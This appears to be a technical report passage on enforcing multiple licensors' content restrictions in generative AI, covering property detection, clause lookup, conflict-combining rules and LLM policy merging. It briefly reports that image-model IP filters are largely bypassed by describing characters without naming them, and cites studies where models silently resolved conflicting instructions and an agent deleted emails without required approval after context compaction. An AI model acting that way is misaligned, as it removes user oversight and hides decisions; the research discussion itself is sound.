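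Training records cannot replace the output check. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model whose developers trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It still produced recognisable pictures of Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse. The operator's logs are more useful. If the software has to load the singer's voice as a separate component, the operator can see in the log when it did so, and detection only has to catch accidental imitations.

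Next, the system looks up each item's owners and compares the limits of each licence with the territory, the user's age and the product. YouTube's *What are policies?* shows how rights-holders can write territorial limits as if-then rules, such as showing a video with advertisements to viewers in the United States and Canada and blocking it elsewhere. An operator also has to decide whose location counts, since a user in Paris can make a clip and send it to someone in Chicago. The product matters because the same character can come under different agreements for different products.

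If the licence has ended or doesn't cover the territory, the operator has no permission to use the item, so the system should treat it as prohibited even though the register returns no active clauses for it. Otherwise, the active clauses are those whose property and limits match, plus any that a licensor has attached to the whole service.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) recommends a design from ordinary computer security, in which separate components store the policies, decide what they require and enforce the decision. When a licence lapses, the operator can then edit one row of the register without changing the rest of the system.

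### One figure, several owners

A register needs to list more than characters. Disney's Sora licence also covered "costumes, props, vehicles, and iconic environments", so the conditions on a helmet could apply to a scene that shows it on a shelf, even if no character appears.

Videomaker's *Landmark agreement means Disney characters are coming to OpenAI Sora* uses Wolverine to explain the licence's exclusion of performers. Users would get a comic-book Wolverine who did not look or sound like Hugh Jackman, the actor who plays him in the films. If a model gave the character Jackman's face, the picture would involve the actor's likeness as well as Marvel's character, and imitating his voice would involve a further right. A detector that returns only "Wolverine" would miss the actor's rights. SAG-AFTRA said it would monitor the deal for compliance with its contracts and with the laws that protect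 image, voice and likeness, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025).

A character is harder to separate from the actor's likeness when the character doesn't wear a mask. Videomaker's list of licensed characters includes animated or illustrated versions of Han Solo and Princess Leia. A drawing that closely follows the films will also resemble the actors, and the studio and the actor may disagree about how close a resemblance must be to count as the actor's likeness.

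An output with sound can have more owners. On YouTube, one company may claim a video's picture and another its sound. A song and a recording of it can also belong to different companies. If the fox sings one of the singer's old ballads, the song may belong to a music publisher with whom the operator has no agreement. The register should therefore have separate entries for the character, face, voice, song and recording, and the detector should look for each.

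### How well detection works

Detectors do best when the user names the character. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from Alibaba that checks requests to image models for five characters, including Elsa, Doraemon and SpongeBob. The test included requests that should pass, such as one for SpongeBob's friend Patrick or for a round blue robot animal that only resembles Doraemon. The classifier was right about 98% of the time with each of five image models. However, every request for one of the five characters used its name, and many of the 10,000 test requests concerned other subjects, which probably made a high score easier to reach. The classifier also gives each request only one character label, so if a request included both Elsa and SpongeBob, it would miss one of them.

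Requests that leave out the name are much harder to catch. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models for Sony AI in March 2026. They sent each model 1,809 requests for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos, some by name and some by description. Three of the models refused about 80% of the requests that gave a name, and most of those they accepted were for logos. When requests left out the name, the 14 models refused only 7–8% of them on average and produced recognisable property in response to 27–28%.

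Refusals are indirect evidence about detection, because a company may recognise a logo and choose to allow it. Three of the 14 models were also open models that ran without a filter and refused nothing. But the gap between named and unnamed requests suggests that many filters depend heavily on the name.

Hoag and colleagues also needed to recognise property in the finished pictures. They compared 14 openly available vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, on 14,809 labelled images. The best model was right on 67.7% of them. A detector that always answered "no" would have been right on about 54%, the share of images that did not contain the property in question. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of real cases it found, was 71.3%.

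These scores may understate what the detectors can do. Each label recorded whether the image contained one particular target, while the detector looked for any character, celebrity or logo, so some detections counted as false alarms may have been correct detections of something else. An operator can also ask a narrower question, such as whether an image shows the studio's fox, and supply the studio's drawings for comparison. The more serious limitation for an operator with many licensors is that Hoag and colleagues told the detector to name only one item per image, starting with the largest. In the haunted-house scene, it would report either the fox or the house, but not both.

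Look-alikes are a common source of false matches. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) describes a test of seven models on 1,000 images of five characters, such as Batman and Super Mario, and of figures that merely resembled them. The models usually flagged more than 90% of the images of the real characters, but they also flagged many of the look-alikes. Without examples, only 37% of the images GPT-4o flagged as Batman showed him. Giving the models a few labelled examples usually raised this share.

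Users can also supply protected material. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) presents a test with 50,000 pairs of queries and content, in which even leading models often failed to recognise copyrighted material or respect its protection, even when it came with a copyright notice. The operator should therefore check uploads for protected material separately rather than rely on the generating model to recognise it.

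Newer models outperform most of those in these studies, so error rates today are probably lower. The character tests also used still pictures, so they provide little evidence of how well a system would recognise an imitated voice or a few bars of a song.

Even a good detector can produce more false matches than true ones if licensed property is rare. Suppose 1 output in 100 contains licensed property, and a detector flags 95% of those outputs and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 outputs, it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly. Many of the false matches would be harmless, because a cheerful scene with an ordinary fox, for example, satisfies the studio's clauses anyway. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for flagging, and run a second, more careful check only when a match would block or change the output.

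An operator can also avoid some of the computation spent on images it would discard by checking them before they are finished. Wang and colleagues checked images about halfway through generation. Their average F1 score across pornography, gore and the five characters was less than two percentage points lower than when they checked finished images.

### Cases that are hard to match

Even with a perfect detector, licensors would have to decide what counts as a match. A user may describe the fox without naming it, or get something close to it by accident. The user's intention shouldn't matter, because the studio's restrictions concern what viewers see. The operator can use borderline cases to settle how close is too close, as it did for "frightening".

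A model can also blend two characters into one. If both remain recognisable, the clauses of both owners should apply. The blend itself may also break a rule against mixing brands, such as those in Fortnite. A detector that can give only one label would report the stronger resemblance and miss the other character.

A picture may imitate a studio's style without containing any of its characters. Copyright generally protects particular works but not style itself, so the register needs an entry for a style only if a licence mentions one, as Disney's agreement with Adobe does. The licensor would then have to supply examples, because a phrase such as "our house style" is as hard to test as "respectful".

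The system should still report the original work when an output is a parody. National laws differ on which parodies need permission, and a licensor may have made the operator promise more than the law requires. The singer's estate, for example, wants to be asked about any parody of the best-known ballad. If the detector discarded a match whenever the output looked like a joke, the estate would never receive the request.

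The last difficulty is a figure whose owner is missing from the register, perhaps because it comes from a small web comic. Under Nguy's proposal, an empty search result never counts as permission to act, and the institution has to choose a fallback in advance. If the detector finds nothing in a picture of a mountain, the operator could fall back on its general rules. If the detector finds a recognisable character but the register lists no owner, the operator has no evidence of a licence, so it could have the model redraw the figure as something generic or ask a person to look for the owner.

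### Three ways of selecting the clauses

An operator can look up clauses in the register by exact match, run a similarity search over their text, or give the model every clause and have it identify which apply.

| Method | What the model receives | How a clause can go missing | Same selection for the same input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Every clause filed under the detected property | The detector misses the property, or the register has an error | Yes, if detection gives the same result |
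| Similarity search | The clauses whose text most resembles the request | The clause and the request have little in common in their wording | Not always |
| Every clause | The whole collection | The model overlooks it or wrongly decides that it doesn't apply | The model receives the same text but may apply it differently |

Exact lookup is the easiest method to audit. If the fox's clauses are missing, a reviewer can see whether the detector missed the fox or somebody filed a clause in the wrong place. But, as Nguy points out, exact systems need the facts in a structured form first. Something other than the register has to turn a phrase like "that cartoon fox from the films" into an entry.

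Similarity search works directly on ordinary prose. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with related meanings, and returns the clauses closest to the request. Nguy proposes averaging the numbers for a whole set of rules and sending every set above a fixed similarity threshold for review. Nguy warns that averaging could hide a rare but important exception, and has not yet reported any test of the method.

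Similar wording is an unreliable guide to which rules matter. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a system for finding conflicts in police policies, gives an example of two conflicting rules. One forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty, and the other requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither appeared among the 20 closest matches to the other. Adding keyword search or returning more results did not help the system find more conflicts. An operator would compare requests with clauses rather than rules with other rules, but could face the same problem. For example, the clause "no other brand named" could apply to a request for a fox singing in a haunted house, although their wording has little in common.

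Baracaldo raises a different objection, that similarity search introduces chance. The same request under the same licences ought to activate the same clauses every time. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents. Exact selection and keyword search always returned the same documents for the same query, but similarity search varied on 40 of the 50 queries. The overlap between its repeated searches averaged 0.61, where 1 means identical results.

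The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a small register. Sulpovar and colleagues used artificial documents and deliberately rebuilt the search index in a shuffled order. Sulpovar also works for the company behind their exact-selection software. Their similarity search used an approximate index, which saves time by not comparing the query with every document. An operator with a few thousand clauses could compare each request with all of them and get the same list each time. But two users who ask for the same scene in different words could still activate different clauses, which is hard to justify to a licensor.

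Giving the model every clause avoids search errors and may suit an operator with three licensors, but it is less practical with three hundred, partly because the length of a rule list can affect how well a model follows it. This approach also relies on the model to identify which clauses apply, and Baracaldo warns that a model is not guaranteed to follow instructions in a prompt.

Most operators should use similarity search to help identify the property, and exact lookup to make the final selection of clauses. If a user describes a fox without naming it, similarity search can find possible matches in the register, and a person or a judge model can confirm the right one. Exact lookup then fetches all of the fox's clauses, including the ban on naming other brands, which a search of the clause text might have missed.

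## Rules for settling conflicts between restrictions

The lookup for the haunted-house request returns clauses from all three licensors, and they seem to conflict over the frightening house and the spoken credit. The operator needs a rule for settling conflicts, but it should first check whether each conflict is real, because a single output may still satisfy all the restrictions.

### Why prohibitions never contradict each other

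If one licensor forbids swearing, a second forbids blood and a third forbids advertising, a clip that contains none of these satisfies all three. Each licensor allows a certain set of outputs, and the operator may release any output that belongs to every set. If A₁ is the set that the first licensor allows, A₂ the set that the second allows, and so on up to n licensors, the allowed outputs are the intersection

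A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

*ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026) describes compliance similarly for the rights language ODRL. When a policy contains only permissions and prohibitions, a situation complies if every event in it is permitted and none is prohibited.

Prohibitions alone can't empty the intersection, since a blank, silent clip breaks none of them. But they can exclude everything the user would accept, and this becomes more likely with each new licensor. Suppose each of ten licensors rules out 5% of users' requests, and every licensor's rules apply to every request. If the licensors' objections are independent, the share of requests that survives is

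0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The operator would refuse four in ten requests, although no single licensor objected to more than one in twenty. If each licensor's rules apply only to requests involving its property, the operator would accept about 90% of requests that involve two licensors' property (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

Independence means that a licensor is no more likely to forbid a request because another does. Real licensors' restrictions probably overlap. The brand rules for Star Wars, LEGO and *Squid Game*, for example, all restrict preaching. When ten licensors each forbid 5% of requests, 95% of requests are allowed if they all forbid the same ones, but only 50% if no two forbid the same one. With two licensors, the share is between 90% and 95% whatever the overlap. The operator therefore gains a lot by applying each clause only to the licensor's own property, and gains more as the number of licensors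 grows. With a hundred licensors whose rules applied everywhere, fewer than 1% of requests would be allowed under independence.

### How obligations create real conflicts

An obligation requires the output to contain something, so the model can't always comply by leaving things out. For example, the estate's credit adds a name to the clip, and the studio's ban on other brands may forbid that name. Two obligations can also conflict, as when the estate and a music publisher each want their own credit to be the first words of the clip.

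A restriction's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is a prohibition or an obligation. "Never show the house looking safe" is worded as a prohibition, but it requires anyone who shows the house to put something frightening in the scene. If the model couldn't comply by removing something other than the licensed property itself, the operator can treat the restriction as an obligation.

Software can find some conflicts before any user makes a request. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) represents each condition as the set of values that satisfy it. Two conditions are compatible if their sets share at least one value and conflict if they share none. If there isn't enough information to work out a set, the software usually returns "unknown".

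In one example, the Bavarian State Library lets people in Europe use its digitised German-language manuscripts for non-commercial purposes. A French archive asks for access from France, in French, for scientific research. The locations are compatible because France is in Europe, but the languages conflict. It is unknown whether the purposes are compatible, because the classification scheme lists scientific research under research and development but doesn't specify whether it is commercial. The language conflict is enough to block the request, and the software identifies it as the cause, so the archive can see what it would have to change.

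Mustafa and colleagues prove that a verdict of "conflict" is always right if the underlying facts are right. New facts can settle an "unknown" but can't reverse a definite verdict. Their test problems used catalogues of places, languages and purposes, and no such catalogue exists for the mood of a cartoon. A licensor's rulings on borderline scenes could partly substitute for one. The publisher hasn't yet explained what it means by "frightening", so whether its restriction conflicts with the studio's is still "unknown".

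This method compares conditions of the same kind, such as one place with another. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) also covers conflicts between different kinds of condition. In its example, one party specifies 30 days of metered use and the other allows no more than ten days from start to finish. Each condition seems fine on its own, but 30 days of use can't fit into ten. A licensor could create a similar conflict by requiring a long spoken credit in an app whose clips last two seconds.

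Three clauses can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. A ten-second clip has room for a six-second credit or a six-second spoken warning, but not both. An operator who checks clauses only in pairs will miss this conflict.

### Combining rules from access control

Baracaldo points out that most tools for enforcing policies on AI handle one policy at a time, while real applications have to comply with several. Access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may read or change what, has dealt with this problem for longer. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language in which different people can write policies separately and have software combine the results. For example, a person may set some of the rules for disclosing their private data, and the company holding it may set others.

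The table shows three of XACML's methods of combination, called "combining algorithms", and three other common tests. It also lists the trouble each could cause between licensors.

| Rule | Which clause wins | Trouble between licensors |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any applicable prohibition | The strictest licensor decides |
| Permit-overrides | Any applicable permission | One licensor's permission cancels another's prohibition |
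| First-applicable | The first applicable clause in the list | Somebody has to choose the order of the list |
| Priority | The clause with the highest assigned rank | Low-ranked licensors have to accept their rank |
| Specificity | The narrower clause | Two clauses may be narrow in different ways |
| Recency | The newer clause | A licensor could win by reissuing its conditions |

A fourth XACML method, only-one-applicable, returns no decision if more than one policy applies. It would stop every scene containing two licensors' property, but an operator could still use it in a service's first months to collect such scenes for people to review.

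Permit-overrides is reasonable within one licensor's conditions. The studio bans frightening content but allows friendly ghosts, and presumably wants the exception to apply. The method makes little sense between licensors. The estate permits comic characters to use the singer's voice, but it doesn't own the fox, so it can't waive the studio's conditions on the character.

These methods choose between "permit" and "deny", so they need an addition to handle obligations. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that generalises XACML, attaches obligations to decisions. In one of its examples, a doctor may write to a patient's record provided that the patient receives an email. The enforcing software must deny access unless it can interpret and carry out every attached obligation. This suits the estate's credit, because the operator would release the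 clip only if the software could add it.

ACAL's obligations suit the publisher's condition less well. Sending an email doesn't change the medical record, but making the house frightening changes the scene that the studio's clause governs. ACAL also defines no standard obligations, so the author of a policy and whoever enforces it have to agree on what each one means.

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* offers three settings for conflicts. Under "perm", the permission overrides the prohibition. Under "prohibit", the prohibition overrides the permission. Under "invalid", the default, any conflict makes the whole policy void. If someone merges policies with different settings and any of their rules conflict, the merged policy is void. In W3C's example, one policy permits all uses of a work and another prohibits printing it, which is a kind of use. If both policies are set to "perm", printing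 is allowed. If the second is set to "prohibit" instead, the merged policy is void because the settings differ.

Voiding everything is sensible while lawyers are still drafting, because it makes them fix the text. In a running service, however, one dispute about printing could remove permissions that nobody disputes. The three settings also cover only permissions and prohibitions, so they don't help when two licensors each demand the first words of a clip.

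### The order of tests in one recent design

A system can also apply several tests in sequence. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose such a sequence for companies that run AI agents. Their software collects every policy statement that matches a request, instead of stopping at the first one, and applies four tests:

1. The statement with the highest priority wins.
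2. If priorities are equal, Deny beats Approve, and Approve beats Allow.
3. If statements still tie, the more specific one wins.
4. If they tie again, the software compares their versions.

Approve means the system pauses until a person agrees, much like the estate's ROUTE clause. Because Deny ranks above Approve, the operator wouldn't ask the estate to approve a scene that the studio forbids. If no statement matches a request, the software denies it.

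The order of the tests can change which statement wins. If the operator stored the studio's ban on frightening content and its exception for friendly ghosts as two statements of equal priority, the ban would win and friendly ghosts would be banned too. The exception is more specific, but the software compares effects before specificity. The operator could avoid this by giving the exception a higher priority or by writing it into the ban itself, as in the studio's finished clause.

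Raghav and colleagues are inconsistent about priority. Their formal model applies it first, but their later account of conflict resolution mentions only effect and specificity. Under the first version, a high-priority permission overrides a low-priority prohibition, which would let an operator favour its biggest partner at the expense of other licensors. The second version is safer between licensors because a permission never overrides a prohibition. The operator can still use priority for rules that outrank every licence, such as the law, and for rankings that the licensors concerned have accepted.

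Whichever order the operator chooses, it should settle known conflicts before giving the clauses to the model, because a model that receives two opposing instructions may follow either.

### How YouTube combines claims

YouTube's Content ID system has combined the wishes of many rights-holders for years. It compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights-holders, each of whom chooses in advance what happens when a video matches. The system made more than 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

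Since several owners can have valid claims on one video, YouTube's *How policies are applied* ranks the possible policies from least to most restrictive:

1. no policy
2. monetize (run advertisements and pay the owner)
3. track (leave the video up and collect viewing figures)
4. block
5. takedown

When rights-holders choose different policies for the same video, YouTube applies the most restrictive one. If the owner of the picture wants advertisements and the owner of the song wants a block, YouTube blocks the video.

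If one owner chooses to track a video, a second owner who chose to monetize it earns nothing from it, though viewers may notice little difference between the two settings. "Restrictive" therefore covers limits on what other owners may earn as well as limits on what the public may see.

YouTube applies the policies country by country. In one of its examples, partner A owns an asset in the United States, Canada and Mexico and wants matching videos blocked, while partner B owns it in the United Kingdom and wants advertisements on them. Viewers in the first three countries can't watch the videos, British viewers see them with advertisements, and no policy applies anywhere else. The two policies don't conflict because the partners' territories don't overlap. If both partners owned the asset in the United States and B wanted only to track matching videos there, YouTube would apply A's block.

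If the records name no owner for an asset in some country, YouTube applies the track policy there and labels it "owner missing". Track ranks above monetize, so one missing ownership record can cost the video's other claimants their advertising income in that country. This default is cautious, but it doesn't block the video.

Owners may also dispute who owns what. YouTube's *Resolve asset ownership conflicts* defines a conflict as several owners together claiming more than 100% of an asset in one territory. If their policies differ, the most restrictive one applies. If they all want to monetize, YouTube holds the revenue for music assets until the owners settle the dispute and then pays it out, while for other assets it only tracks the videos until the dispute is settled. Meanwhile, the owners can email each other, give up their claims or ask for a transfer of ownership.

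YouTube sometimes overrides every owner's choice. According to its *Learn about copyright claims*, YouTube blocks any Short (a brief vertical video) that is longer than a minute and has an active claim. The block applies whatever policy the owner chose, even if the owner would have preferred to collect advertising revenue.

An AI operator can copy much of this, including the separate treatment of territories and the provisional outcome during a dispute between owners, but not the ranking. The ranking works because every YouTube policy is one of five actions on a single scale. Neither "nothing frightening" nor "no endorsements" is stricter than the other, since each forbids things the other allows. For content restrictions, "most restrictive wins" therefore has to mean that every applicable prohibition counts, a rule called deny-overrides.

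### The haunted house under three rules

The limits of the three licences are easy to combine because they simply intersect. Suppose the user is 20, lives in Lyon and makes the request before the voice licence ends. All three licences then apply, and the content clauses decide the matter. (A ban on mixing brands, like those in Fortnite, would have ended it at once.)

Suppose also that the operator reads the unclear words in the strictest way, so that a frightening house always breaks the studio's clause and the singer's name always counts as a brand. The three rules then give different results. Under the priority rule, the operator ranks the studio first, the estate second and the publisher third.

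| Rule | The house | The credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | A frightening house breaks the studio's ban, and a mild one fails the publisher's condition | The singer's name breaks the studio's ban, and silence fails the estate's condition | Refusal |
| Priority | Mild, because the studio outranks the publisher | Omitted, because the studio outranks the estate | A clip that breaks the publisher's and the estate's conditions |
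| Specificity | Frightening, because the publisher's clause covers one place and the studio's covers the whole clip | Spoken, because the estate's clause covers one name and the studio's covers all brands | A clip that breaks both of the studio's conditions |

Deny-overrides gives a refusal here only if the operator also treats an unmet obligation as a denial, as ACAL does. Priority and specificity each produce a clip, but the operator would breach at least one licence. A combining rule in the operator's software doesn't change what the operator promised, so these two rules are safe only if the licensors agreed to them beforehand. The specificity result is also open to argument, because the studio could reply that its finished clause lists particular images and sounds and is therefore narrower than a general demand for fright.

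The refusal depends entirely on the pessimistic assumptions, so the operator should test them before turning the user away. The credit is the easier problem, because if the studio's ban on brands applies only while one of its characters is seen or heard, the credit can play over a blank screen after the fox has gone. The estate would then get its credit without the singer's name ever appearing alongside the fox.

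The house needs a ruling. The studio's finished clause allows darkness and scares that end in laughter, so the operator could send the publisher a storyboard in which the fox sings in a pitch-dark hall, a door slams, and the fox jumps, then laughs. If the publisher accepts this as frightening, the intersection contains a clip the user asked for, and deny-overrides allows it.

XACML judges a fixed request, such as one to open a particular record, and Content ID judges a finished video. A generative model can make many different clips from the same request, so the operator should have it look for one that satisfies every clause. If the model refused as soon as two clauses seemed to clash, it would turn down requests it could have met with a different camera angle or a happier ending.

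Now suppose the publisher rejects the storyboard because a laugh spoils the fear, and insists that the danger last until the end of the clip. The studio forbids ending a clip with a character in danger, so no clip with both the fox and the house can satisfy both licensors. The operator then has three options.

- It can refuse the request.
- It can offer a changed request. The conflict involves only the fox and the house, so the user has to give up one of them, and changing the voice wouldn't help. The fox could sing in an ordinary old house, or a newly invented cartoon bat could sing in the haunted one.
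- It can ask the licensors for an exception. The studio was worried about children of about five, and the publisher's licence already excludes users under 16. The studio might relax its clause for this group, though it may point out that a teenager can show the clip to a younger brother or sister.

When a user is waiting, offering the changed request is usually best. The operator can ask the licensors afterwards and store their answer for the next person with the same question.

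### Should the most restrictive licensor win?

The main argument for "most restrictive wins" is that the operator's only right to use the fox comes from the studio's licence. If it isn't clear whether the licence covers a scene, the operator should assume that it doesn't. Raghav and colleagues build a similar presumption into their software, which denies any request that no policy statement matches. A wrong release can also do more harm than a wrong refusal, which deprives one user of one clip, because a release may breach a contract and can spread before anyone withdraws it.

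The rule also lets each licensor rely on its own prohibitions without reading anyone else's, because no other licensor can weaken them. Under a rule based on priority, specificity or recency, the studio would have to ask what the operator had promised to others, and most of those contracts are private.

One objection is that the strictest licensor ends up setting the rules for everyone. If the studio forbids frightening content anywhere in a clip with the fox, that restriction also applies to the publisher's house whenever the two appear together, and the publisher loses uses it would have welcomed. YouTube's missing-owner policy similarly affects other claimants' income.

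Tying each clause to its licensor's property answers most of this objection, because a strict licensor then affects only the scenes that contain its property. In the earlier calculation, this raised the share of requests allowed from 60% to 90%. The objection still holds within those scenes, but the strict licensor also loses out because its own character appears less often. The operator can count how many requests each clause blocks and show the licensor the figures. A studio that learns its ban on brand names blocks thousands of harmless clips may decide to narrow it.

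Another objection is that the rule blocks lawful uses. Some parodies need no permission, although the argument from permission assumes that every use does. Unless the operator has promised its licensors otherwise, doubt about the licence does not justify blocking a use that needs no licence.

YouTube's record suggests that automated copyright claims do affect lawful uses. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims in 2024, or roughly 12 million. More than 65% of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour, typically because the claimant withdrew or didn't answer in time. These figures don't give the overall error rate, because people may dispute only their strongest cases, and others may accept a wrong claim to avoid the trouble of arguing. But many claims fail when challenged, and under "most restrictive wins" a single bad claim is enough to block a video.

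Errors also add up as more clauses apply. Suppose each check wrongly reports a breach in 2% of harmless clips, and the checks err independently. One check would block 2 harmless clips in 100, but ten checks together would block

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

A user of a generative model is also in a weaker position than a YouTube uploader, because when the model refuses a request, the user has no finished work to defend. An operator that adopts deny-overrides should therefore let users ask for a review of refusals.

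The operator can also reduce these losses by separating "no" from "don't know". Mustafa and colleagues complain that existing ODRL software defaults to denial because it can't interpret many conditions, and so blocks legitimate data sharing. Their third verdict lets a system report that it lacks information. An operator could refuse when a clause clearly forbids a scene and ask the licensor when the clause is unclear, as the Approve effect allows. The operator would still refuse while waiting for an answer, or apply the licensor's chosen default in a live conversation, but the answer can settle later cases.

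The last objection is that the rule can't settle a conflict between two obligations. When the estate and the music publisher both require a clip to open with their credit, neither demand is stricter than the other. Refusing to make the clip satisfies both, because neither obligation applies if the clip doesn't exist, but it turns a dispute about the order of two credits into a ban on every clip that contains the song. Refusal also fails for obligations that don't depend on a particular output. If the studio's contract requires the operator to offer users at least one new fox clip every week, refusing to make any would breach it.

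When an operator can't meet two owners' obligations at once, it needs an agreement with them instead of a combining rule. If their credit requirements conflict, for example, one credit could be spoken and the other shown on screen, or the owners could take turns. The operator has the best chance of getting this agreement before it signs with a new licensor, when it can compare the new obligations with those it has already accepted and decline any it can't meet.

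## One merged policy or a separate policy for each licensor

After choosing rules for settling conflicts, an operator still has to decide how to store the licensors' clauses. It can rewrite them into one document, or keep a separate policy for each licensor and load only the ones a request needs. It can also avoid most conflicts by forbidding the model to use two licensors' property in the same output. The choice affects how easily the operator can explain a refusal and how much work it has when a licence ends.

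### How a language model merges policies

Two research teams have described how they get a language model to merge policies, though neither works with licences. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniAPO*, present a system that automatically improves the prompts for labelling text, images and videos. The system keeps producing new versions of a prompt, and a model merges them in five steps:

1. Extract every rule from each policy.
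2. Merge rules that express the same idea, and keep the clearest wording.
3. Where rules clash, keep the one that is preferable for "general practicality and broad applicability", discard the others and add a short note explaining why. If the rules can coexist under different conditions, keep them all and state the conditions.
4. Keep a rule that appears in only one policy if it is sensible, broadly useful and "not unreasonably specific". Otherwise remove it and record the reason.
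5. Check that the result is consistent, covers every major scenario, repeats nothing and stays under 4,096 words.

These steps suit their purpose because the system tests each new prompt on labelled examples, so a merge that drops a useful rule should lower the score. But a licensor's clause binds the operator even if it is narrow or impractical.

Merging even similar rules can change what a licensor asked for. LEGO bans preaching about sensitive topics, and Netflix bans making statements about them. A model could treat these as the same rule and keep LEGO's wording because it is clearer. The merged rule would allow a neutral election quiz, which Netflix's wording arguably forbids.

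In the haunted-house example, the studio's ban on frightening content covers more scenes than the publisher's condition about one house, so "broad applicability" favours the studio. The model might instead compromise by stating that the house must be frightening except when the fox is there, but the publisher asked for a house that is always frightening. The estate's spoken credit could also be left out, because no other licensor asks for one. With a hundred licensors, the word limit would leave about 41 words for each, fewer than the 47 in the studio's finished clause on frightening content alone.

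*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) merges policies to create training tasks for AI agents. Some tasks involve two simulated services, such as a hospital and an insurer, each with its own policy. A model looks for contradictions, such as one service's strict privacy rule and the other's requirement to share data, and reconciles them. It also writes "bridge rules" for situations that neither policy covers. For example, if one service takes bookings and the other takes payments, a bridge rule might allow payment only after the booking is confirmed. Markers in the text keep each software tool's conditions from being applied to unrelated tools.

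Licensors could also use bridge rules, such as "When the fox is in the haunted house, every scare must end in laughter." The services in AgentSkiller are simulated, so nobody has to consent to a new rule, but an operator would need approval from both the studio and the publisher.

A better starting point for licences is the merging prompt in *V-Gym* (2026), which consolidates changes to an AI agent's written instructions. The model may not invent changes, and if the evidence doesn't settle a conflict, it must keep the existing rule and report the issue as unresolved. It also records the source of each change separately from the instructions, and software checks those references. An operator could adapt this prompt by requiring the model to keep every clause and leave all conflicts between licensors for people to settle.

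### What can go wrong in a merge

A model may settle a conflict without mentioning it. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. When the researchers asked whether the roles were compatible, 96% of the answers mentioned the conflict. When they set an ordinary task instead, half of the answers did not mention it. In 45% of the answers the model took one side, and 35% of the apparent compromises still favoured one role. *ConInstruct* (2025) likewise found that models were good at detecting conflicting requirements but often carried on without telling the user.

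Neither study tested merging, and a model may report more conflicts when its instructions ask for them. Still, the gap between the two kinds of answer suggests that the operator should detect conflicts in a separate step before merging. Mason (2026) goes further in *Arbiter*, arguing that the model that has to act on contradictory instructions cannot be the one that detects the contradictions.

Mason divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into 56 blocks and found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, in which one part required constant use of a to-do list and others banned it during particular tasks. Mason judged that a mechanical check for overlapping scopes and opposite effects could have caught 20 of the 21. This is a good reason to store each clause's trigger, scope and effect separately, so that ordinary software can compare many clauses.

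Merging can also lose a licensor's exact words. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents and then reverse each edit, which should have restored the original. After 20 steps, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. After two steps, all three scored above 94%, so an operator who checked only the first merge might see little wrong. Newer models probably do better, but a licence can depend on a small choice of wording, such as "preach" rather than "make statements".

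Shortening a text can also remove rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an AI agent cleaning up an inbox had to get the user's approval before deleting anything. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until the software replaced the long conversation with a summary. It then deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. To avoid losing rules this way, the operator can let the model group and compare clauses but have ordinary software copy the approved wording into the merged document.

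A merged document also makes refusals harder to trace. Suppose the operator combines the studio's ban on frightening content with a similar one from a toy company, and the model then refuses a scene. If the merged rule doesn't record both sources, the operator can't tell which licensor to ask for an exception. When Sun and colleagues combine databases, they avoid a related problem by adding the original service's name to each table. An operator could label clauses the same way, for example "studio-04".

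It also helps to link similar clauses instead of replacing them with one. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) includes a prompt for classifying a pair of rules as duplicates, as a general rule and a more specific one, or as rules that partly overlap, conflict or are independent. The model compares only rules in the same category, which avoids checking every pair. Even exact duplicates from different licensors should be kept as separate records, because one licence may end before the other.

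When a licence ends, the operator can't just delete that licensor's rules from a merged document. If the merge dropped the publisher's condition in favour of the studio's, the operator has to restore the publisher's condition when the studio leaves. The operator can edit the merged text or rebuild it from the original clauses. Repeated editing lets errors accumulate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting entries in place damaged AI agents' stored notes more than any other part of the updating process, while deleting entries without rewriting the rest helped. Rebuilding avoids accumulated errors, but the model may word other licensors' rules differently each time, so the operator has to test everything again.

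A list of changes makes both a merged policy and separate policies easier to review. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes a document-updating system that lists changes in content separately from changes in wording. A licensor could use such a list to check changes to its own clauses without rereading the whole policy.

### Conflict reports in IBM's policy tools

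IBM's Granite.Trust tools include a program that compares two policies and reports possible conflicts. It first uses similarity scores and shared keywords to estimate whether the policies cover the same topic, related topics or different ones. It then reports three kinds of difference, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Report | Meaning | Example between licensors |
|---|---|---|
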